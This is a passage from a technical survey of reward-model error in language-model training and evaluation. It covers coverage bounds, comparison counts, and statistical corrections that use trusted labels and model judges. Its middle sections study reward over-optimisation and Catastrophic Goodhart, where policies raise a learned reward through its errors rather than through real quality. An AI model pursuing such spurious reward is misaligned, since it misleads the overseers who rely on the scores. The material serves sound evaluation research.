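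Errors close to this limit can occur. Suppose the learned reward is exactly right except on answers with an invented citation, which it scores 1 and careful raters would score 0. If such answers make up 1% of the training distribution, L is 0.1. If they make up 18% of the policy's outputs and the other answers keep their relative proportions, C is 1.98. The bound is then 0.198, and the average learned reward is too high by 0.18.

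Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of two coefficients, one for the prompts and one for the policy at the worst prompt. If coding questions make up 1% of the training prompts and 20% of the evaluation prompts, the prompt coefficient alone is 2.2.

Comparisons can determine the policy's gain over the reference policy, which wrote the training outputs, and a similar argument bounds the error in this gain. If the evaluator uses prompts from the training population, replacing w by w − 1 in the proof shows that the error is at most √χ² times the root-mean-square deviation of e from its average for the same prompt. Adding a different constant to e for each prompt therefore does not change the bound. For C = 2, the factor √χ² is 1.73.

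### How fast coverage is lost

The coefficient grows quickly with length, since w is a product of T next-token ratios. Suppose each next-token distribution has a χ² divergence of 0.01 from the one that produced the training data, whatever the preceding text. This is a small change, equivalent to raising a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.55 when it has only one alternative. Over 500 tokens, E_P[w²] is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, and C is about 12. With L = 0.1 the bound is 1.2, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. Keeping C at 2 would require a per-token divergence of 0.0028.

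If the training outputs came from a sampler that discards unlikely tokens, C is infinite if the new policy can produce any of the discarded tokens. Otherwise, an evaluator with access to both models' probabilities can estimate C² by averaging w over the new policy's outputs. With 1,000 outputs, the standard error in the 500-token example is about 35% of the true value. At 1,000 tokens, it is about four times the true value, because a few rare outputs with very large ratios dominate the average.

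It is often better to compare the distributions of some feature of the output than the distributions of the whole text. The proof still works if the error depends only on that feature. In the citation example, only the share of answers with invented citations mattered. But it is hard to know which features the error depends on.

Selection changes the distribution in a way that can be calculated exactly. In best-of-k sampling, the system draws k outputs from a reference policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. If an output beats a fraction u of the reference policy's outputs, its ratio is w = k·uᵏ⁻¹. Averaging w² over u between 0 and 1 gives k²/(2k − 1), so

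C = k / √(2k − 1).

The coefficient is 1.5 for k = 4 and 7.1 for k = 100. It does not depend on the length of the outputs.

### Why the training error stays hidden

An evaluator who can estimate C still needs L, and Tang and colleagues note that pairwise labels do not normally reveal it. For example, if one target reward ranges from 0.1 to 0.4 on some prompt and another is 0.5 higher on every output, raters produce the same comparisons under both, but L can differ by as much as 0.5.

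Held-out comparisons don't fully measure the error in the predicted preferences either. Pukdee and colleagues split the expected training loss into a part that comes from raters' inconsistency, which no model can reduce, and a part that measures how far the predicted preference probabilities are from the true ones. With one label per pair, an evaluator can estimate only the sum. A high loss could mean that the reward model is bad or that the outputs are closely matched, and the evaluator needs several judgements of the same pair to tell which.

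### How many comparisons it takes

For a simple class of reward models, theory does relate the error to the number of comparisons, M. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the score is linear: s(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ is a known list of d features. In practice, these features might be the activations of a frozen network just before its last layer. If the Bradley–Terry model holds with true parameters θ⋆, the fitted parameters θ̂ satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

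‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_Σ ≤ constant · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²M)).

This form of the bound requires that the comparisons determine θ in every direction; otherwise the bound has an extra term. The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error, over the M training pairs, in the predicted reward difference between the two outputs. Halving this error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes about twice as many for the same error.

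The factor γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest possible lead R, or 1/(2 + eᴿ + e⁻ᴿ). The lemma for pairs has R/2 in place of R, but the version for rankings uses R. When one output nearly always wins, each comparison reveals little about the size of its lead. Raising R from 2 to 5 makes the bound 16 times as large, so the same guarantee takes about 250 times as many comparisons. The leading constant has no stated value, so the result gives a rate but can't be used to calculate a margin.

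Zhu and colleagues bound the error in a policy's average score by subtracting a reference vector v from the policy's average features and measuring the remainder relative to the spread of the training comparisons. In their example, two outputs have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so comparing them gives information about the weight on the second feature but not the first. The error in either output's score therefore has no finite bound, but the error in the difference between their scores does.

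Real reward models are nonlinear, and for these the bound of Zhu and colleagues contains a term that stays constant as the developer collects more comparisons. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) remove this term in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so the parameter error goes to zero as M grows. They assume that the true reward belongs to the class being fitted, that the score is smooth in its parameters, and that the comparisons carry information in every direction of parameter space.

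The last condition is very hard to meet for a large network. Each comparison supplies one direction, so M must be at least the number of parameters. A fully trained 7-billion-parameter model would need at least 7 billion comparisons. A single bias term that adds the same constant to every score also violates the condition. The result is therefore more relevant when the developer trains only a small part of the network. The second version of the result replaces the unknown true parameters with the learned ones, so a developer can compute the quantities it uses and look for pairs that would add a missing direction.

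### Training against the reward model

Developers often train a policy to raise its learned reward and then report the trained policy's average learned reward. The sampling guarantee still holds if the evaluator draws fresh prompts after training ends, and the margin for 1,000 outputs remains 0.043.

Training can increase the reward-model error because it moves the policy towards outputs with high scores, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe the simplest case, in which the learned reward is the target reward plus independent noise. If the target reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in learned reward is a gain in target reward.

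In that model the target reward at least keeps rising. Gao and colleagues found that in practice it eventually falls. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the raters. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against these. For each policy they measured d, the square root of its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy, and the gain in target reward. The curves were close to

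d(α − βd) for best-of-k sampling, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. The best-of-k curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to k = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction at k = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, though the gap between its learned and target rewards was about the same. A penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning acted much like stopping early and did not raise the target reward reached at a given divergence.

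Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible outputs and prove that choosing the output with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 of target reward on average for any number of comparisons M above one, so more data need not solve the problem. A pessimistic rule lowers the scores of rarely compared outputs, and its loss shrinks as 1/√M.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The coverage bound allows for the worst case, in which the largest errors fall on the outputs that the policy has made more likely. The harm that a given KL divergence can do depends on how common large errors are.

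For any t > 0, a standard inequality bounds the policy's average error by

E_Q[e] ≤ (KL + ln E_P[exp(te)]) / t.

Suppose e averages zero on the training distribution and has tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation L. The logarithm is then at most t²L²/2, and the best choice of t gives a bound of L√(2·KL). Mroueh and Nitsure prove a square-root bound of this kind for the gain in learned reward in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. For the error, the square-root bound grows much more slowly than the coverage bound. In the 500-token example, the KL divergence is 2.5, so with L = 0.1 the square-root bound is 0.22, compared with 1.2 before.

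The table shows both limits for best-of-k sampling with L = 0.1, where the KL divergence is ln k − (k − 1)/k.

| k | KL divergence | C | Limit from coverage | Limit with thin-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.9 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 7.1 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 22.4 | 2.24 | 0.34 |

The last column depends entirely on the assumption about tails. The invented-citations example violates this assumption because its error is either 0 or 1. The KL divergence in that example is 0.37, so the thin-tailed formula would allow the average error to change by at most 0.09, but it changes by 0.17.

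A reward with no upper limit is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than every exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the initial policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

The proof moves a little probability far into the tail of the reward distribution. Suppose the initial policy's reward exceeds a large number x with probability 1/x². A new policy gives 0.1% of its probability to outputs with rewards above 10,000, which have a probability of one in a hundred million under the initial policy, and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by at least 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.01. If the probability of exceeding x were e⁻ˣ instead, the same change would require a KL divergence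 of about 10. When the extreme rewards come from errors and the target reward has light tails, nearly all of the increase is spurious, so the new policy is hardly better than the initial one. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the target reward are independent, both have light tails and the target reward is unbounded, then weakening the KL penalty raises the average target reward without limit. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

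Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to real models by scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, which had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger one to score 16,000 outputs of a chat model. The distributions looked close to a bell curve, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring sequence received 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never write it. If the chat model produced it 1% of the time, its average score would rise by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.

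This is reassuring about these two models, but 16,000 outputs can easily miss a kind of output that appears once in 20,000, and the tests examined the reward rather than its error. Keeping the learned reward between 0 and 1 rules out the catastrophic case, because a small KL divergence can then change an average only slightly. By Pinsker's inequality, the change is at most √(KL/2), or 0.07 at a divergence of 0.01. The limits must apply to the reward of each output. Kwa and colleagues point out that squashing the average reward instead makes matters worse, because the policy then gains little from any real improvement that increases the divergence.

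### Limits on what optimisation can gain

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how much target reward any method can extract from an imperfect reward model. They use the same two ingredients as the coverage bound, for one prompt at a time. They prove that for every selection method and every coefficient C of at least 4 that the initial policy permits, there is a problem on which the method's target reward is at least C·L/4 below that of some policy with a coefficient of at most C. So the dependence on coverage is not an artefact of the Cauchy–Schwarz step. They also prove that best-of-k sampling gets worse once k is too large. Their alternative penalises the χ² divergence by accepting or rejecting sampled outputs, and it stops degrading beyond a certain number of samples. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-k sampling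 rose and then fell as k increased, while the new method's accuracy did not fall.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a model in which the target rewards of outputs are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation τ. If the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most κ, its gain in target reward is at most

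τ √(2 · min(κ, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The term in κ is the square-root bound again. The other term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and the policy can't expect to do better than the best of those. With p = 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises this ceiling from 4.2τ to 5.2τ. Once κ exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling and may well do harm.

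They tested the rule on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of human raters. For their smallest learned reward model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak target reward, and a curve in ln M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, ln M fitted that model slightly better. The square root was clearly the better fit only for the two larger models, trained on noiseless labels. The evidence is therefore strong for very slow growth but weaker for the exact formula. The theory also treats an output that nobody compared as completely unknown, whereas real reward models generalise from similar outputs.

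Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study policies that maximize the average learned reward minus η times the KL divergence from the initial policy. The best policy multiplies the initial probability of each output by exp(r/η), where r is its learned reward, and rescales. An output that the learned reward overrates by 0.5 therefore gets e^(0.5/η) times the weight it should have relative to a correctly scored one, which is 2.7 times at η = 0.5 and 148 times at η = 0.1. These weights grow exponentially. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say the resulting loss does too, but it cannot exceed 1 when the target reward lies between 0 and 1.

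Their formula for the policy also gives a limit on coverage that doesn't depend on length. If the learned reward lies between 0 and 1, the ratios w for one prompt differ by a factor of at most e^(1/η), and a short calculation gives

C ≤ ½ (e^(1/(2η)) + e^(−1/(2η))).

This is 1.5 at η = 0.5 and 74 at η = 0.1, provided the reward model's training outputs came from the initial policy on the same population of prompts. These values hold only for the ideal policy. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, best-of-k sampling came close to the ideal trade-off, but three standard training methods fell well short of it.

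Monteiro Paes and colleagues also explain when averaging several reward models helps. If the models' errors are independent and average to zero, the policy's loss of target reward shrinks as one over the square root of the number of models. Models fine-tuned from the same base tend to share errors, and the policy then converges to the one that is best for their shared, mistaken reward. Agreement among such models is therefore weak evidence that L is small.

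## Correcting the average with a small set of trusted labels

The coverage bound on the reward-model error depends on C and L, which an evaluator can rarely measure well. An evaluator who can pay careful raters to score some of the policy's own outputs doesn't need either quantity. The ratings estimate the average target reward directly, but a few hundred give only a rough estimate. The learned reward model can easily score many more outputs, so it makes sense to combine its scores with the ratings.

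### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, average the learned reward over a large sample and subtract its average error on a small labelled one. Suppose the evaluator scores n outputs, each for its own prompt, and raters label a separate m outputs from the same policy and population of prompts. With e = r − r⋆ for the error on one output, the estimate is

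J̃ = (average of r over the n scored outputs) − (average of e over the m labelled outputs).

Suppose a reward model gives 10,000 outputs an average score of 0.70. On 500 labelled outputs, the reward model's average is 0.71 and the raters' is 0.62, so the mean error is 0.09 and the corrected average is 0.70 − 0.09 = 0.61. Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator.

The first average has expected value J and the second has expected value J − J⋆, so their difference has expected value J⋆. This holds regardless of the reward model's quality. Adding a constant to every learned reward changes both averages equally, so the unknown offset in Bradley–Terry scores does not affect the difference.

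The two samples are independent, so their variances add:

Var(J̃) = τ²/n + τ_e²/m,

where τ_e is the standard deviation of the error. The average of the m labels alone has variance τ⋆²/m, where τ⋆ is the standard deviation of the target reward. Since τ_e² = τ² + τ⋆² − 2ττ⋆ · corr(r, r⋆), the corrected average has the smaller variance when

corr(r, r⋆) > (1 + m/n) · τ/(2τ⋆).

If the two rewards are equally spread out and n is very large, their correlation must exceed 1/2. The size of the average error doesn't matter. For example, a reward model that overrates every output by exactly 0.3 has τ_e = 0, and the correction removes its error completely.

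### Intervals with a finite-sample proof

Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a general rule for combining intervals. If a valid interval for J and a valid interval for the mean error have failure probabilities that sum to δ, then subtracting every value in the second from every value in the first gives an interval that contains J⋆ with probability at least 1 − δ.

With Hoeffding's bound for both intervals and δ/2 for each, the margin is

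√(ln(4/δ)/2n) + 2√(ln(4/δ)/2m).

For 10,000 scored and 500 labelled outputs at δ = 0.05, the margin for the corrected average is 0.015 + 0.132, or about 0.15. Hoeffding's margin for the 500 labels alone is 0.06. The second term includes a factor of 2 because the reward model's error, like the difference between two policies on a shared prompt, has range 2. Hoeffding's bound must hold even for a reward model that gives 1 to half the outputs when raters would give 0, and 0 to the other half when raters would give 1. Multiplying the moment generating functions of the two averages, instead of splitting δ, reduces the margin only to 0.12. Even with unlimited scored outputs and a perfect reward model, this smaller margin would be twice the margin from the labels alone.

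A variance-based bound can be tighter when the reward model is more accurate. Suppose the learned and trusted rewards each have a standard deviation of 0.3 and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.1, so their correlation is 0.94. The table gives 95% margins, assuming that the sample standard deviations equal these values.

| Scored outputs | Labels | Bound | Corrected average | Labels alone |
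|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | Hoeffding | 0.147 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 500 | Empirical Bernstein | 0.072 | 0.060 |
| 10,000 | 500 | Normal approximation | 0.011 | 0.026 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | Hoeffding | 0.047 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | Empirical Bernstein | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | Normal approximation | 0.003 | 0.008 |

At 500 labels, the empirical Bernstein margin is 0.072, of which 0.047 comes from the term for the error's range. That term falls to 0.005 at 5,000 labels. With twenty scored outputs per label, the corrected average begins to give a smaller margin than the labels alone at about 1,600 labels. With betting intervals, this should happen at a smaller number of labels. The leading terms of these intervals at 500 labels are 0.022 for the corrected average and 0.036 for the labels alone, though the true margins are somewhat larger.

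### Tuning the correction

A weak reward model can make the corrected average worse than the labels alone. A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the learned reward by a weight λ in both averages. With λ = 0 it ignores the reward model, and with λ = 1 it is the estimator above. The best weight is cov(r, r⋆)/((1 + m/n)τ²), and it brings the variance down to

(τ⋆²/m) · (1 − corr(r, r⋆)²/(1 + m/n)).

This variance never exceeds that of the estimate from the labels alone. With many scored outputs and a correlation of 0.8 between scores and labels, it is 36% as large. But the evaluator has to estimate the covariance from the same few labels. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate exactly how much error this adds when the scored sample is unlimited.

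For normally distributed rewards, the tuned estimate beats the labels alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(m − 2). This threshold is 0.24 at 20 labels and 0.045 at 500. Using the same labels to choose λ and to compute the estimate generally introduces a small bias. Cross-fitting avoids this bias by choosing λ on one half of the labels, applying it to the other half, swapping the halves and averaging the two results. It raises the threshold to 1/√(m/2 − 2), or 0.35 at 20 labels. If the learned reward is pure noise, cross-fitting multiplies the variance by 1 + 2/(m − 2), an 11% increase at 20 labels.

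Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data with a correlation of 0.81. The formula for normal data predicts an improvement from 8 labels onwards with cross-fitting, but the improvement began at about 20, so the formula can be optimistic. Without cross-fitting, the usual variance estimate is always below the one for the labels alone, even when the true variance is higher. At 20 labels, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true mean only 87% of the time.

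Tuning λ can't make the Hoeffding interval narrower than it is at λ = 0, because the bound uses only the range of the difference r⋆ − λr, which is 1 + λ for positive λ.

### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Evaluators most want help with the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the evaluated model can at best halve the number of labels needed.

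For right-or-wrong answers, the limit follows from the variance formula. Suppose the policy answers correctly with probability J⋆, and the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than J⋆. The most informative judge of this kind errs only by failing right answers. If its accuracy is exactly J⋆, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 1 − 1/(2J⋆). With unlimited verdicts, m labels then give the same precision as 2J⋆m labels used alone, which is less than 2m. For a policy that is right 90% of the time, a judge with 90% accuracy can therefore reduce the number of labels needed from 1,000 to 556 at best.

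A judge that also passes some wrong answers saves fewer trusted labels. In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues found savings "even more modest" than the theoretical limit.

### Correcting pass/fail scores by the judge's error rates

Pass/fail scores allow a different correction. Let q₁ be the judge's sensitivity, the probability that it passes a right answer, and q₀ its specificity, the probability that it fails a wrong one. The judge's pass rate is then p = q₁J⋆ + (1 − q₀)(1 − J⋆), and solving for J⋆ gives

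J⋆ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. Their example judge, with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, passed 84% of the strong model's answers. The formula gives (0.84 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.9, which is the model's true accuracy.

In practice, the evaluator estimates q₀ and q₁ from the labelled outputs, and dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 magnifies any errors in those estimates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered correction has a smaller large-sample variance than this method for every imperfect judge that is better than chance, and that, for pass/fail scores, the optimally tuned version reaches the lowest variance possible without further assumptions. The next table applies their formulas to the same judge, with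 J⋆ = 0.5 and unlimited verdicts.

| Method | Variance × m | Labels for a standard error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.25 | 625 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.42 | 1,042 |
| Prediction-powered | 0.19 | 475 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.16 | 391 |

If q₀ = q₁ and the policy is right half the time, the sensitivity–specificity correction beats using the labels alone only when q₀ and q₁ are above about 0.85. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges against human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges.

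Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena data, with three pairs of models and 41 to 49 labels for each pair. Their 90% intervals had an average width of 0.27 to 0.30 with tuned prediction-powered correction, 0.35 to 0.44 without tuning, and 0.76 to 0.96 with the sensitivity–specificity correction. By the usual formula, the labels alone would give a width of about 0.24 to 0.26, so using these judges did not narrow the intervals.

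The one advantage of the sensitivity–specificity correction is that the labelled outputs can contain a different share of right answers than the policy's outputs do. Suppose 25% of the labelled answers are right, while the policy is right 50% of the time. The example judge passes 45% of the labelled answers, so its mean error there is 0.20. Prediction-powered correction subtracts this from the judge's pass rate of 0.60 on the policy's outputs and gives 0.40. The formula above still gives the correct value of 0.50, as long as the judge's error rates on right and wrong answers stay the same.

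Some bias may be worth accepting when labels are very scarce. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) fit the pass rate and the judge's error rates together by maximum likelihood, but restrict the error rates to 75% credible intervals computed from the labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. Fitting separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. Neither version provides a finite-sample interval.

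### Testing whether failures are rare enough

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether the policy's failure rate is below some limit a. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the sensitivity–specificity relation into a test. Suppose the judge flags a fraction t of the bad outputs and a fraction f of the good ones. A policy that fails at exactly the limit would then have a flag rate of a′ = f + (t − f)a. The test certifies the policy if the flag rate on n outputs is below

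a′ − 1.645 √( a′(1 − a′)/n + a²t(1 − t)/m_b + (1 − a)²f(1 − f)/m_g ),

where the labelled set contains m_b bad and m_g good outputs, and 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of certifying a policy at the limit. The last two terms under the root allow for errors in the estimates of t and f.

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 10%, and there are 10,000 judged outputs and 500 labelled ones, 50 of them bad. If the judge flags 90% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones, the policy is certified when the flag rate is below 15.7%, which corresponds to a failure rate of 7.1%. The same kind of test on the 500 labels alone certifies the policy when the observed failure rate is below 7.8%, so using the judge makes certification harder. If the judge flags only 2% of good outputs, the threshold corresponds to a failure rate of 8.5%, and the judge helps. False alarms matter more than misses here because good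 outputs are far more common than bad ones.

Feng and colleagues describe this as finite-sample control of the risk, but their theorem bounds the risk by 5% plus terms that shrink as one over the square root of the sample sizes, and it doesn't state the constants in those terms. They acknowledge that the test relies on a normal approximation, which can be inaccurate when the labelled set is very small or failures are rare. The theorem is also stated for a given labelled set, but it can hold only on average over such sets, because scoring more outputs with the judge doesn't correct a bad estimate of f from a fixed set.

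Feng and colleagues suggest, for future work, using Clopper–Pearson limits on the flag rate, on t and on f. Giving each limit a third of the risk would produce a true finite-sample test. With the better judge in the example, this test would certify the policy only if the estimated failure rate were below about 6.7%. An exact test on the 500 labels alone would certify it below about 7.6%, so the judge's advantage disappears once the guarantee has to be exact. In the paper's experiments, prediction-powered tests usually had more power than the proposed one. The main benefit of modelling the error rates is that the evaluator can see what is wrong with the judge.

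### Calibrating the score and checking each policy

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, convert the judge's score to the scale of the labels by fitting a non-decreasing curve f that predicts the label from the score, optionally with response length as a second input. They then average f over all the scored outputs and add the average of r⋆ − f over the labelled ones. This is prediction-powered correction with f as the learned reward. Because the same labels are used to fit f, the prediction for each labelled output comes from a curve fitted without that output.

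The experiment used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five policies: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a modified system prompt, Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 supplied the labels at about 16 times the cost. The results therefore measure how well the method recovers GPT-5's ratings, not human ratings.

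Intervals from the raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. Intervals that treated the fitted curve as exact contained it 15% to 52% of the time, depending on the sample sizes. Adding the correction and refitting the curve on each of 2,000 bootstrap samples raised coverage to about 95%. These figures exclude the unhelpful policy. Calibration had a smaller effect on the ranking of policies, raising the share of pairs in the right order from 90.9% to 94.4%.

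A curve fitted to one policy's outputs may be wrong for another policy's, even on the same prompts, because a new policy can write in a style that the judge overrates. Landesberg and Narayan therefore label some outputs from each policy and test whether the average of r⋆ − f is zero. The curve fitted to the base policy passed this test for the copy, the modified prompt and the larger model. For the unhelpful policy the average was −0.31, so the calibrated score was far too high. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own answers by 0.065.

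The recommended size for this check is 50 to 200 labels per policy. At that size, a pass is weak evidence that the bias is zero, because with 100 labels Hoeffding's margin for the mean residual is 0.27. Instead of relying on a pass, an evaluator who has these labels can use them to correct that policy's average and report the wider interval.

The variance formula also gives the best way to divide a budget between scores and labels, which is to set the ratio n/m to τ/τ_e times the square root of the cost of a label divided by the cost of a score. If a label costs 16 times as much as a score, and the standard deviations are τ = 0.3 and τ_e = 0.1, the evaluator should score 12 outputs for each one labelled.

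Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with the sensitivity–specificity correction on 9,999 human preference judgements. Their method's intervals were nine times narrower, partly because the correction reduces a continuous score to pass or fail, which discards information. But when they changed the share of positive labels in the labelled set from about 50% to 30% or 70%, their method's estimate was off by 0.14, while the correction's bias stayed below 0.007.

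### Reweighting another policy's outputs

An evaluator can in principle reuse labels from an old policy π₀ to evaluate a new policy π by weighting each old output by the ratio w from the coverage bound, here π(y | x)/π₀(y | x). But the spread of these ratios grows quickly with the length of the output.

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how much information remains after weighting. For the three policies that differed from the base in Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, it was 0.4% to 0.7% of the actual sample, so nearly 5,000 weighted outputs were about as informative as 20 to 35 unweighted ones. For the copy of the base, every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100%, but it was 26%, evidently because the probabilities that the model provider reported for the same text were not reproducible.

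They then smoothed the weights by making them depend only on the judge's score. This raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 99%, but the estimates ordered only 47% of policy pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. The high effective sample size is part of the problem, because it leaves every policy with nearly the same estimate as the base policy. At 95%, the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so reweighting can move the average by at most 0.23 standard deviations of the reward.

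Smoothing also can't supply outputs that the old policy rarely produced. Landesberg and Narayan define a region of typical text that contains 90% of the new policy's outputs, and measure how often the old policy's outputs fall in it. The figure was 80% for the copy but only 19% to 49% for the others. They recommend reweighting only when the figure is above 70%, which in their experiment was true only of the near-identical copy. Sampling new outputs from π and scoring them avoids the problem and is usually cheap compared with labelling.

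### Where the labels come from

All of these corrections depend on how the evaluator chose the labelled outputs. Suppose the reward model overrates short answers by 0.02 and long ones by 0.15, and half of the policy's answers are long, so the average error is 0.085. If raters label only short answers because those are quicker to read, the correction removes only 0.02, and the result is 0.065 too high however many answers they label. The evaluator can choose some outputs more often than others if it knows the probabilities and divides by them, as *CELEUS* does. Raters' refusals to label are harder to handle. If raters return no label for 10% of the chosen outputs, the missing target rewards could be anywhere between 0 and 1, which adds as much as 0.1 to the width of any valid interval.

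The labelled outputs also have to come from the policy under evaluation, as the example of the unhelpful policy showed. After a developer fine-tunes the policy, the old labels no longer measure the reward model's error on its outputs. The reward model also must not have been trained on the labels used to correct it, because its errors on them would be unusually small. The evaluator can hold those labels back from training or use cross-fitting.

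The correction treats the labels as the truth. Random mistakes by raters that average to zero only widen the interval, but if raters score outputs 0.05 too high on average, the corrected estimate is also 0.05 too high on average. When raters disagree, the way the evaluator combines their labels changes the quantity being estimated. If 60% of raters would pass an output, a majority vote gives it 1 and an average gives it 0.6. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which examines judges on tasks such as summarising code, found that pooling the labels of raters who disagree often makes a model judge appear to match or surpass people. An evaluator who wants the average opinion of a group of raters can assign a randomly chosen rater to each output. Each label is then a noisy but unbiased estimate of the group's average for that output, so the proof that J̃ is unbiased still holds.
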